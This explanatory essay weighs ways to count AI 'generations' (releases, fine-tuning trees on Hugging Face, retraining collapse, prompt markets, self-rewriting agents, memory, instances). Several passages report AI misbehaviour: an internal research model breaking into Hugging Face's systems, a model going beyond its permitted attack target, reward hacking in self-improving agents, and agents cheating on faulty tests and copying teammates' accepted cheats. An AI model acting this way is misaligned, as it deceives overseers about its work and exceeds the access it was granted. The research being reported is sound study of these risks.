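A model exists before its release, which is the date the public can start using it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* mentions that staff tested Opus 4.5 before its launch on 24 November 2025, and its technical name includes the date 1 November. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, then extended it to paying customers over the following days.

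A delay before launch does not affect T if it is the same for every model, because the gap between releases then equals the gap between births. But the delay is seldom the same. Opus 4.1 is stamped 5 August 2025, the day it launched. Its successor, Opus 4.5, launched 111 days later, but its stamp is only 88 days later. If the stamps show when Anthropic finished each model, using release dates would overstate the length of that generation by about a quarter.

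Some parent models have no release date, because developers usually fine-tune a pretrained network before they sell it. Brockman called GPT-5.5 "a new base", and OpenAI may have built GPT-5.6 on the same base. The two models would then be siblings, and the 77 days between their releases would not be a generation.

Restricted models cause a similar problem. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a "Mythos-class" model that it had made safe for general use. The earlier Claude Mythos Preview is a plausible ancestor of Fable 5, but it does not appear in the company's list of launches.

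An unreleased model can also influence a later one without being its parent. Thurrott reports that one of OpenAI's internal research models broke into Hugging Face's systems and that GPT-6 has additional safeguards as a result. OpenAI also built a new test around the incident. GPT-6 may have inherited nothing from the research model, since the influence came only through what the engineers learned.

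Developers keep older models available when they release new ones. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 Claude models as active, the oldest from October 2025. Opus 4.1 stayed available for exactly a year, and Anthropic launched five more Opus models in that time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free users had GPT-5.6 Luna by default, while only customers on more expensive plans could use GPT-6 Pro.

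In Lo and Zhao's model, individuals live for one generation, reproduce and die, so the whole population is replaced at once. When AI versions overlap, only some of the computing power moves to the new one. Suppose a new release scores 10 points higher on some trait and runs on 40 per cent of the developer's capacity by the time the next one appears. The population average, weighted by capacity, has then risen by 4 points rather than the 10 that an evolutionary model with discrete generations would have predicted.

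Even a retired model is not necessarily extinct. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, and Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, is still available to paying subscribers. An old model could in principle have offspring years later, as a stored seed can. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 and its later return don't count as a death and a second birth either.

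### Selection and change between releases

Despite these problems, releases have two properties that a generation needs. First, developers and customers select among models at release. Developers decide which candidates to release and which releases to build on, and large customers run their own tests before they switch. The trading firm Jane Street and the legal AI company Harvey both told OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in their tests. OpenAI chose these quotations for its launch announcement, so they are poor evidence of how good the model is, but they show that customers compare models.

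Models also compete for computers, much as Lo and Zhao assume. Anthropic retires old models to ensure that it has capacity for new ones.

The second property is that a release can bring large changes that stay in the weights. In one test of whether a model would go beyond the target it had permission to attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. On AutomationBench, a test of automated office work, the score rose from 18.1 to 41.4 per cent.

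Other traits hardly changed. A general index of intelligence from the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 60.9 to 61.2. A single release can therefore be a large evolutionary step for one trait and almost none for another, so a modeller has to measure the change in the trait under study.

It is harder to show that selection caused any of these changes. OpenAI trained GPT-6 to respect limits, so the model may have improved for reasons unrelated to customers preferring better-behaved models. Customers also have limited choice. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model and recommends a replacement, but after retirement it rejects any request for the old model.

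If every user of a retired model moves to its recommended successor, the old model leaves one successor regardless of its merits. That step involves no selection, just as there was none among the ten customer versions that all became shorter together. Selection can still occur where users have a real choice, for example between Claude and GPT or among the 16 active Claude models. Lo and Zhao list selection by the organisations that develop and deploy AI among the things their model omits.

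There are also few releases to learn from. The Opus line went through seven steps between May 2025 and September 2026, and some of those may not have been from parent to offspring, so anyone estimating a selection coefficient from them has at most seven data points. The number of copies in use does not add data points, because every copy of Opus 5.5 has the same weights.

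## Counting each fine-tuning or retraining run

A fine-tuning run looks more like reproduction than a release does. It starts from one model's weights and produces a changed copy, while the original stays available to produce more. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines this formally as a tree. A pretrained model is the root, and every other model has exactly one parent:

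child's weights = fine-tune(parent's weights, training data, settings)

A model's parent is the model whose weights the run started from, so nobody has to infer ancestry from version numbers. Siblings are also easier to find than they are when counting releases, because anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it.

But each run adds a generation only if it starts from the previous run's weights. If the developer of the invented assistant starts every weekly run from the same base model, a year of runs produces 52 siblings, all one generation from the base, rather than 52 generations.

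### Family trees on Hugging Face

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. People who upload a model there can add a tag that names the model they started from. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to build family trees that connect each child model to its parent.

Besides ordinary fine-tuning, the tags cover adapters (small trained additions like those that LoRA produces), merges of several parent models, and quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely to use less memory.

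IBM's Granite 3.1 language model is the root of a five-generation tree of 147 models. It has 18 children, of which five are fine-tuned models and the rest are quantised copies. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Granite therefore has 18 offspring if quantisation counts as reproduction, and five if it doesn't.

There is a good case for leaving quantised copies out of the count. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that 99.41 per cent of quantised copies had no models derived from them. People generally prefer to fine-tune the original, which performs better.

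Some trees are nearly 40 generations deep, but most lines are short. Counting only fine-tuning, Laufer and colleagues recorded 191,072 models with a parent, of which 40,922 also had a grandparent and 10,965 a great-grandparent. Only the models with a grandparent, about a fifth of those recorded, can contribute to a three-generation test of inheritance.

### Inheritance of licences and tasks

Laufer and colleagues treat a model's metadata as its DNA. This is the structured text that Hugging Face stores about each model, including its licence, supported languages and task, such as translation or image classification. A child model's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98 per cent of 320,065 inheritances, and its task differed in 23 per cent.

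If each generation carries the same independent chance of change, the probability that a licence passes through five generations unchanged is

(1 − 0.1498)^5 ≈ 0.44

or about 44 per cent. For a task it is about 27 per cent. These are rough figures, because some licences change more readily than others, and most changes go from restrictive licences towards permissive ones, which affects predictions over several generations.

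Siblings were more alike than parents and children, the opposite of what random mutation would produce. If licences changed at random at the observed rate, a parent and child would share a licence 85 per cent of the time, but two siblings would share one only about 72 per cent of the time, since either could have changed. Laufer and colleagues compared all the metadata and concluded that children tend to depart from their parent in similar ways. For example, base models often list many languages, while their descendants list one or a few, usually including English.

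Some of this similarity may come from how people upload models. Around 30 per cent of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated, so siblings may share text that the same software wrote. Siblings also share a tag naming their parent. The parent lacks this tag, so siblings would look more alike unless the comparison excluded it.

More importantly, none of these "genes" are weights. A developer can change a licence by editing a line of text, without any training, and fine-tuning can change how a model behaves without changing its licence, task or languages. The figure of 14.98 per cent is therefore a mutation rate for licences, and a modeller would have to measure separately how often a behaviour such as flattering users changes. The family trees would still show which models to compare.

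### Models without descendants

Most models on Hugging Face have no descendants. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, built a network of 685,139 related models from data collected in February 2026. About 624,000 of them had a parent, but only 29,286 of those, or 5 per cent, also had a descendant. Some of the others were too new to have any.

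A few models produce most of the offspring. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) found that 52 of 4,121 models accounted for 80 per cent of all fine-tuned models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 90.1 per cent of 109,211 models to 161 roots.

Developers also keep building on a parent model after its children appear. For each model with both a parent and descendants, Wei and colleagues looked at the new models that appeared in the following 90 days. They scored the model 1 if all of these built on it alone and −1 if all of them built on its parent alone. The average score was −0.53, with most models close to −1. Developers usually return to the older model, so generations overlap heavily and the average age of a parent at each birth can be high.

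Such unequal success isn't enough to demonstrate strong selection. A model may attract many developers because a famous company released it or because it runs on a cheap computer. A trait unrelated to those advantages can still become common because one of the 52 successful parents happened to have it. Counting the thousands of descendants as separate successes for the trait would greatly overstate the evidence for selection.

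### Parent-child intervals from upload dates

Hugging Face records when each model first appeared on the site, so a modeller can estimate the generation time T by subtracting each parent's date from its child's and averaging over all parent-child pairs. Suppose a base model appears on day 0 and has fine-tuned children on days 10, 30 and 200, and the day-30 model has a child on day 90. The four gaps are 10, 30, 200 and 60 days, so T is 75 days.

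Someone who collected the data on day 100 would miss the longest gap and get an average of 33 days. Data from the real platform have the same problem, because many parents are recent and will have more children later. Other features of the data also distort the average.

| Problem | What the dates show | Effect on the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Old parent, uploaded late | The parent appears younger than it is | Too short |
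| Missing intermediate model | A grandchild appears to be a child | Too long |
| Several saved stages of one training run | One run appears as a chain of generations | Too short |
| Many versions uploaded together | One gap counts many times | Too short or too long |

Hugging Face dates every model from before 2 March 2022 to that day. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so a model fine-tuned from it in April 2022 would appear to have a parent one month old instead of about three years old. Bhandari and colleagues excluded GPT-2 and the early BERT models for this reason. Newer dates can be wrong too. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) describes models whose developers began work on them publicly on GitHub before uploading them to Hugging Face.

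Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than 30 per cent of models have a listed parent. Of the 33,870 parent models they identified, 1,612 were no longer on the platform, including a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion listed as the parent of 3,038 other models. Wei and colleagues note that the data does not record Qwen3 as a child of Qwen2, though the two are major versions of the same Alibaba model.

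Horwitz and colleagues call a series of saved stages a "snake" and a set of siblings trained with different settings a "fan". A snake is development within one individual, so a modeller should count it as one birth. Someone with access to the weights can often tell the two apart, because models that appeared close together in time have similar weights in a snake, and this link is weaker in a fan.

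The order of the dates is much more reliable than the gaps between them. The parent appeared before the child in 99.73 per cent of the recorded pairs.

There appears to be no published average for the parent-child interval. Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) come closest in *Racing to Release*, where they measured the days between each of 66,935 derived models and its base model. They used these gaps to study which models receive the most likes, but did not report the mean or median gap. An average from their sample would probably be too short, because they left out models that appeared more than a year after their base model. They also left out models with fewer than five likes and fewer than five downloads.

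Two other studies give a rough idea of the pace. Bhandari and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of fine-tuned models that a base model has accumulated t months after its release:

number of offspring = e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The parameter λ sets the eventual number of offspring, μ sets how soon they appear, and σ sets how spread out they are. For most base models, μ was close to zero and σ was around 0.1. Taken literally, these values mean that nearly all of a typical base model's offspring appear about one month after its release. But the counts are monthly and most base models have few offspring, so the fit is weak evidence about exact timing. The most popular models can keep gaining offspring for more than a year.

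Vake, Šinik and colleagues (2025), in *Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, studied models on a public leaderboard and found that developers had exhausted most of the useful ways to improve a base model about a month after its release. Progress then slowed, but fine-tuning continued. A month is a reasonable guess at the generation time for a popular model's early offspring, but the average for all offspring could be several times longer. Until someone publishes a better figure, a modeller could try one to six months, which gives between two and twelve generations a year.

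### Retraining on a parent's output

A developer can also retrain on an older model's output, much as in distillation, and Gilestro counts one round of this as a generation. In the simplest version of the evolutionary model, what an AI model knows is a list of items, each with a probability of appearing in its output. An item could be a fact, a skill or a way of behaving. Each generation has three steps:

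1. Draw n samples from the parent's output.
2. Add m samples of real data, if any are available.
3. Give each item in the child a probability equal to its share of the combined samples.

Without real data, this is exactly the Wright–Fisher model with no selection or mutation. Its individuals are training samples, so n is the number of training samples, not the number of AI models.

Gilestro measures diversity, H, as the chance that two items drawn at random from a model's output are different. H is 0.75 if four items are equally likely and zero if only one is left.

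Diversity falls because some of the parent's items leave more copies in the sample than others, purely by chance. Suppose we draw two items from the child. With probability 1/n, both trace back to the same training sample, so they must be identical. Otherwise they trace back to two separate samples from the parent, which differ with probability H. On average, each round therefore multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/n, and after t rounds

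H_t = H_0(1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 200, each round removes 0.5 per cent of the remaining diversity, and half is gone after about 138 rounds. That takes 138 years if the developer retrains once a year, or 2.7 years if it retrains every week.

| Samples per round | Rounds until diversity halves | Retraining yearly | Retraining weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 138 | 138 years | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 6,931 | 6,931 years | 133 years |
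| 1,000,000 | 693,147 | about 693,000 years | about 13,300 years |

The choice of clock changes each estimate by a factor of 52, but the number of samples per round can change it far more. With a million samples, drift hardly affects overall diversity within any period a developer would care about.

Rare items are much more likely to be lost. An item that makes up 0.1 per cent of the parent's output has an 82 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 200, so it will probably vanish in the first round, when overall diversity has fallen by only 0.5 per cent. The lineage cannot recover it after that unless it is reintroduced from outside.

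Researchers call the wider problem model collapse. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) summarises the early experiments as showing that a model trained repeatedly on its own output first loses rare content and then declines in quality. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) connected this with genetic drift before Gilestro did, comparing the loss of diversity in language models to a Wright–Fisher population in which one variant eventually replaces all the others.

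Gilestro also tested the idea on a small image generator trained on handwritten digits. The training images showed the ten numerals in three stroke thicknesses, making 30 kinds of digit. In each generation, a fresh copy of the network was trained only on digits drawn by the previous one. Within fifteen generations, only one kind remained, a blurred shape. Fifteen generations would take 15 weeks if the network were retrained weekly, or 15 years if it were retrained yearly.

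Real networks do not follow the drift formula exactly. The image generator favoured its most common digits, so it lost diversity faster than drift alone would predict. Networks that generated sequences collapsed more slowly than predicted because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. A modeller therefore has to measure how a particular kind of network departs from the formula before using the formula to predict when collapse will occur.

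The formula also assumes that each round discards the previous round's data, but developers often keep it. According to the same summary in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, collapse does not occur when data accumulate across generations, and it is slow when each round uses a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that, according to later analyses, the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and the effect should be weaker in more realistic training.

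### Adding real data

Real data can prevent the collapse. The image generator kept all 30 kinds when about 10 per cent of its training digits in each generation were real. Real data act like immigrants in population genetics, bringing back variants that the local population has lost.

Gilestro derived the level at which diversity settles. When real samples are a small minority, the share of the original diversity that survives is approximately

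2m/(2m + 1)

where m is the number of real samples in each round. One real sample keeps about two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95 per cent. The total size of the training set drops out of the formula, so the number of real samples matters and their percentage does not.

Because m is measured per generation, the same yearly supply of real data protects a lineage less if the developer retrains more often. Suppose a developer has 52 new real samples a year and draws 200 samples from the parent in each round. With weekly retraining, each round has one real sample, and about 67 per cent of the original diversity survives in the long run. With yearly retraining, each round has all 52, and about 99 per cent survives. A modeller therefore needs to know the generation time as well as the yearly supply to predict how much diversity survives.

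Overall diversity is again a poor guide to whether rare items survive. An item that appears on average once in 10,000 real samples has only a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a round that includes 10,000 of them. Real data also help preserve rare items only in the topics they cover. In a simulation with ten topics, about half of one topic's rare items survived when all the real data went to that topic, compared with 7 per cent when the same amount was spread evenly across the ten.

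Gilestro also used real examples in an experiment in which language models inherited weights. Three lineages started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. In each of six generations, Gilestro trained the parent's adapter in each lineage on 300 examples of a new skill and 150 of old ones. Lineages that never merged finished with about 80 per cent accuracy across the six skills and retained the first skill they had learned.

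Lineages that had to merge with another lineage in every generation did well at first, but their accuracy later fell from 65 to 27 per cent. One suspected cause was a conflict between two skills that required different answer formats, "yes/no" and "1/2". To test this, Gilestro repeated the experiment with those skills introduced in either the first two generations or the last two. The lasting collapse began in generation five when the skills came first, and in generation four when they came last, before they had been introduced.

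The timing of the collapse seemed to depend on the number of generations, but each generation also added one skill and a fixed amount of training, so the experiment cannot separate these causes. If accumulated training is responsible, lineages with shorter training runs would last for more generations, and a forecast based on the number of generations would predict their collapse too early.

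## Counting changes to prompts, memory and agent code

An agent's behaviour depends on the text its model reads and the code that runs it, as well as on the model's weights, so it can change while the weights stay fixed. Both the text and the code are easy to copy. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent has a system prompt that tells it to offer a refund first. The shop copies the prompt for a second agent but changes one line to make this one offer a replacement first. The two agents run on identical weights, but the second has a parent, differs from it and can pass its changed prompt on to a third.

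Operators change this kind of text often. Programmers who use AI coding agents usually keep a file of instructions for the agent in each project, with a name such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that 67 per cent of the files for Anthropic's Claude Code had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of edits). Agents make some of these edits themselves. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 6,006 projects with such files, looked closely at 396 that had switched from one of these file names to the other, and found that 26 per cent of the ordinary edits to CLAUDE.md in those projects carried a mark of AI authorship.

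An edit like this is growth. A birth happens only when someone starts a new agent from a copy. The difference can be hard to see from file names alone. In 629 projects in the census, CLAUDE.md was just a link to AGENTS.md, so agents that look for different file names were reading the same text. Any edit to that text reaches all of them at once, and none of them is the parent of another.

### A simulated market in prompts

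Pilgrim and colleagues built a small market in which agents could inherit only a system prompt. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. They started with different rewrites of one short prompt, in which the agent worked for an arithmetic service and was to submit a numeric answer. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

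Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The first market had a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. The second had no fines but charged one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The agents had no memory, and nobody told them the rules or how they were doing.

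In the neutral condition there was no money, and the experimenters replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer | Founding lineages left | Replacements per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 0.74 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 1.99 |
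| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 2 |

By the last round, accuracy in both markets differed significantly from accuracy in the neutral condition. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent in the second market, which is the more surprising result because that market neither rewarded nor penalised accuracy. Agents that wrote out their working were more often right, and the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. Selection for short answers favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", so accuracy fell as answers got shorter.

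Most agents survived most rounds, so the 25 rounds were not 25 generations. The first market had 20 agents and averaged 0.74 replacements per round, or about 18 in total, so its population turned over 0.9 times. The second market's population turned over about 2.5 times. If a company ran the same markets and reviewed its agents once a month, the number of replacements would equal the number of agents after 27 months in the first market and 10 months in the second.

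The count also affects how much of the change we attribute to selection. Accuracy rose by 57 points in the market with fines and by 29 points without selection. If the 29-point rise was more than chance, it suggests that Sonnet tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. Comparing the two conditions over the same number of rounds leaves 28 points for selection. But agents were replaced 2.7 times as often without selection, so Sonnet had more chances to rewrite prompts. Accuracy in that condition rose by about 12 points per turnover. At that rate, rewriting would explain only about 11 of the 57 points in the market with fines, leaving 46 for selection. This assumes that every rewrite adds roughly the same amount.

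Turnover is only a rough substitute for the generation time, T. In the market with fines, an agent that got its first three answers wrong went bankrupt after the third, while one that was always right could stay for the whole run and leave many offspring. Some lines of descent therefore went through several generations while others went through none. Pilgrim and colleagues recorded every agent's parent and published their data, so a modeller could calculate T directly.

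The speed of change in this market is a poor guide to speeds elsewhere, because every agent used one model on one kind of problem, and a single rewrite could replace the whole prompt. The second market hadn't settled by the end either. Its agents were still spending an average of 160 tokens to earn 100 units, so the average agent was heading for bankruptcy.

### Agents that rewrite agent code

The code around a model controls which tools an agent has, how many attempts it makes and what it reads before each step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent rewrite this code for itself. A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Their version replaces the proof with a test and keeps an archive of past agents:

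1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A separate model reads a record of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on coding problems, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The models' weights never change. One run started from a single simple agent, produced 80 new ones in about two weeks, and cost about $22,000. The best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test which uses real faults in software projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

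Only 41 of the 80 agents could still edit code, and many of those were siblings or cousins, so there were fewer than 80 generations. The paper's appendix lists the six changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent, including a tool for replacing a single piece of text in a file and a routine that generates several solutions and picks the best. That agent is therefore six generations from the first. Those generations were at most 2.3 days apart on average, although the program produced a new agent about every four hours.

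Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a similar system called AIDE². It rewrites the code of an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training a small model or improving an algorithm. Every proposal starts from the best agent so far, and the new version replaces that agent only if it earns a higher grade on data the agent never sees. In the main run, the system made 99 proposals in eight days and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778.

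| | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the new code | The parent | A separate agent that stays the same |
| New agents in the run | 80 | 99 |
| Length of the run | About 2 weeks | 8 days |
| Average time per new agent | 4.2 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Generations from first agent to best | 6 | 7 |
| Average time per generation on that line | At most 2.3 days | About 1 day |

Nobody can set the number of generations in such a run in advance. Two other runs of AIDE² under the same rules accepted two and four rewrites. Within the main run, the gap between accepted rewrites ranged from 4 to 22 proposals, or from about eight hours to nearly two days. To predict next month's progress, a modeller would need to know how often proposals succeed as well as how fast the system makes them.

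The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents weakens selection as the run goes on. An agent that solves half its test problems is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves a fifth of them, if neither has offspring yet. But the rule divides an agent's chances by one plus its number of working offspring, so the two are about equally likely to be chosen once the better agent has nine and the other still has none. A selection coefficient measured early in the run would be much too high later on.

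This rule for choosing parents helps weaker agents, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues changed the rule so that the top scorer was always the parent, the best SWE-bench score was only 39.7 per cent.

AIDE² also changed traits that its grade did not measure. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents for reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. In this test, agents did this by writing code that ran fast on its own but gave little of that speed-up in real training. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55 per cent for the first agent to 32 per cent for the last. This side effect of selection was beneficial, unlike the harmful one in Pilgrim and colleagues' market.

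Some inherited changes have no effect. The final AIDE² agent has a rule that penalises solutions with unusual scores, to avoid choosing one that was just lucky. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on past runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a useless variant spreads because it is near a useful one, and the same can happen when a single rewrite contains several changes. Counting every inherited line of code as an adaptation would therefore overstate the effect of selection.

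In these two systems, the procedure for producing offspring stays largely fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code agents can rewrite. Their agents added a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance, and the improved procedure also helped produce better agents in a subject it had not been developed on. If the procedure is heritable, the mutation rate and generation time can themselves evolve, so a modeller cannot safely measure them once and treat them as constants.

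### Memory as learning and as inheritance

Lo and Zhao treat learning that passes to later generations as a separate mechanism from natural selection, so a modeller must distinguish passing on an agent's memory from only updating it. A hypothetical assistant that rewrites its memory once a day has made 90 rewrites after 90 days, but it is still one assistant with no offspring. If its operator then starts ten new assistants from copies of the memory file, that is one generation with ten offspring, and the gap between parent and offspring is 90 days. The daily rewrites determine how much the parent has learned by then.

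The file may not contain everything an agent has learned. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with a habit of cheating. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent could therefore report the fault or submit correct code that failed, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

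In one experiment, some agents saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, then continued in the same conversation to a new problem, with no cheat in view. On the new problem, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had never seen a cheat. In another experiment, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. The corresponding cheating rates were 39 and 32 per cent.

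Seeing the cheat raised later cheating by 38 points within one agent, but by only 7 points in its successor. With 168 agents in each group, the 7-point gap could easily be due to chance. A modeller who measured this effect within a conversation and assumed that notes passed all of it on would overstate inheritance at least fivefold. Other notes might pass on more, especially if they included the cheating code.

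### Habits that spread between agents

Agents can also pick up habits from others running at the same time. This creates no new agent, so the interval to measure is the time between one agent acquiring the habit and another acquiring it from it, rather than the time between the origins of a parent and its offspring. Epidemiologists measure the same interval for diseases, as the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. They use it as T in the same kind of growth calculation, with R0 as the number of people one case infects.

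In Vaid's team experiments, agents worked in groups of 4 or 16 and could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Each step in the spread of cheating took one round, because agents saw only the previous round's code.

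Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and the other 191 could do either. On one programming problem, with the honest agents silent, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, a factor of about 1.4 per round. If a round took ten minutes, the rise would take half an hour, with no change to any agent's weights and no new agents.

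In the first of those rounds, about 21 agents (11 per cent of 191) cheated, but only the planted agent's six neighbours could have seen a cheat. Most of the early cheats must have had another origin, so it would be wrong to conclude that each cheat caused 1.4 others. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, which suggests that some agents start cheating without a cheat to copy. In evolutionary terms, the habit arose repeatedly by mutation as well as spreading by copying, and fitting a growth curve to the total would mix the two.

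The spread of cheating also depended heavily on conditions. When honest agents posted warnings about the test, cheating was at 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without the warnings. On the other problem Vaid gave the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Even when an AI reviewer checked the code and rejected nearly every cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

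The results also depended on which AI model was used. Most of these experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. Susceptibility therefore depends on the weights, or at least on the AI model, and can change from one release to the next, while the habit spreads from round to round. An evolutionary model of both processes needs a separate time scale for each. Using the release interval for the spread of cheating would represent a half-hour process as taking months.

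### What survives the next release

A fast change in memory or code may have no lasting effect if the developer discards it when a new model arrives. The carry-over fraction, k, is the share of what agents acquire during use that survives into the next model release.

Suppose an invented agent's memory shifts some trait, such as how cautious it is, by 0.01 units a day. After 365 days the trait has moved by 3.65 units. The developer then releases a new model, and the amount that survives is

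k × 0.01 × 365

If the new model starts with an empty memory and learned nothing from the old agents, k is 0 and the trait returns to where it began. If k is 0.1, the new model starts 0.365 units from the old starting point. A modeller who ignored the reset would predict a shift of 36.5 units after ten yearly releases. If k is 0.1 and the retained shifts add up across releases, the surviving shift would be 3.65 units.

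More frequent releases do not necessarily change this total. With a release every 73 days, memory moves the trait by 0.73 units between releases, and 0.073 units survive each reset. Five such releases a year again add up to 0.365. However, agents drift only 0.73 units before each reset, compared with 3.65 under yearly releases. That difference matters for the worst behaviour in a given year, even though the long-run change is the same.

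Acquired changes can survive in two ways. In the simpler one, the operator attaches the old files or code to the new model. For example, a project's CLAUDE.md stays in place when the model behind Claude Code changes. But the new model may respond differently to the same text or code, so keeping everything does not guarantee that k is 1.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine give some idea of how much k can vary. They ran the best agents' code with models other than the one used to select it. The last column below gives an estimate of k, which is the gain with the new model divided by the original gain.

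| Test and model | First agent | Best agent | Gain in points | Share of original gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, original (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 | 1.35 |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 | 0.33 |
| Polyglot, original (o3-mini) | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 | |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 | 0.08 |
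| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 | 0.07 |

The move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the closest to an ordinary new release, and on SWE-bench the code helped the newer model more than it had helped the older one. On Polyglot, nearly all the benefit disappeared. The Claude models already scored higher on that test with the first agent's code than o3-mini did with the best agent's, so the changes may have fixed weaknesses that the Claude models did not have. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but the SWE-bench results support this much better than the Polyglot results do. A modeller can't assume that a value of k for one trait, or one pair of models, holds for another.

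The other way is for the developer to train the new model on what happened while the old one was in use. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on conversations from its consumer plans if users allowed it. OpenAI's policy at the time was to use conversations from individual ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out. Both companies excluded business customers' data by default. These policies show that habits acquired in use could reach the next model's weights, but they don't establish the value of k. A developer may filter out conversations that contain a habit, or train against it, in which case k could be negative.

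Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set would cause lasting misbehaviour. A developer could test this by training two versions of the next model, one with the affected conversations and one without, and giving both an empty memory. The difference in misbehaviour between the two versions, divided by the shift in the old agents, would estimate k for that trait.

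## Counting the lifetime of a running instance

An agent's notes can change within minutes, and the instance that writes them may not last much longer. Instances are the most numerous candidates for a generation, and they are the easiest to time because an operator can log every start and stop. They also resemble organisms more than releases do, since each one begins, uses resources for a while and ends.

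Lo and Zhao's model of coexistence uses instances as its individuals, but even there a generation lasts a whole training-deployment cycle.

### Many copies of one file

An instance begins when an operator loads stored weights and a prompt. It inherits from those files, and from the previous instance only if something was saved. Two instances of the same files can behave differently because models generate words partly at random and users ask for different things. But the next instance inherits none of those differences, so the event fails the second test.

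Virologists distinguish two ways a virus can copy its genome inside a cell. In "stamping machine" replication, all the new genomes are made from templates of the one that infected the cell, so every copy is one generation from the original. In "geometric" replication, the new genomes serve as templates too. Schulte, Draghi and colleagues (2015), in *Experimentally guided models reveal replication principles that shape the mutation distribution*, fitted a model of both to measurements from cells infected with poliovirus. They found that the virus replicated geometrically and that the offspring leaving the cell were about five generations from the original.

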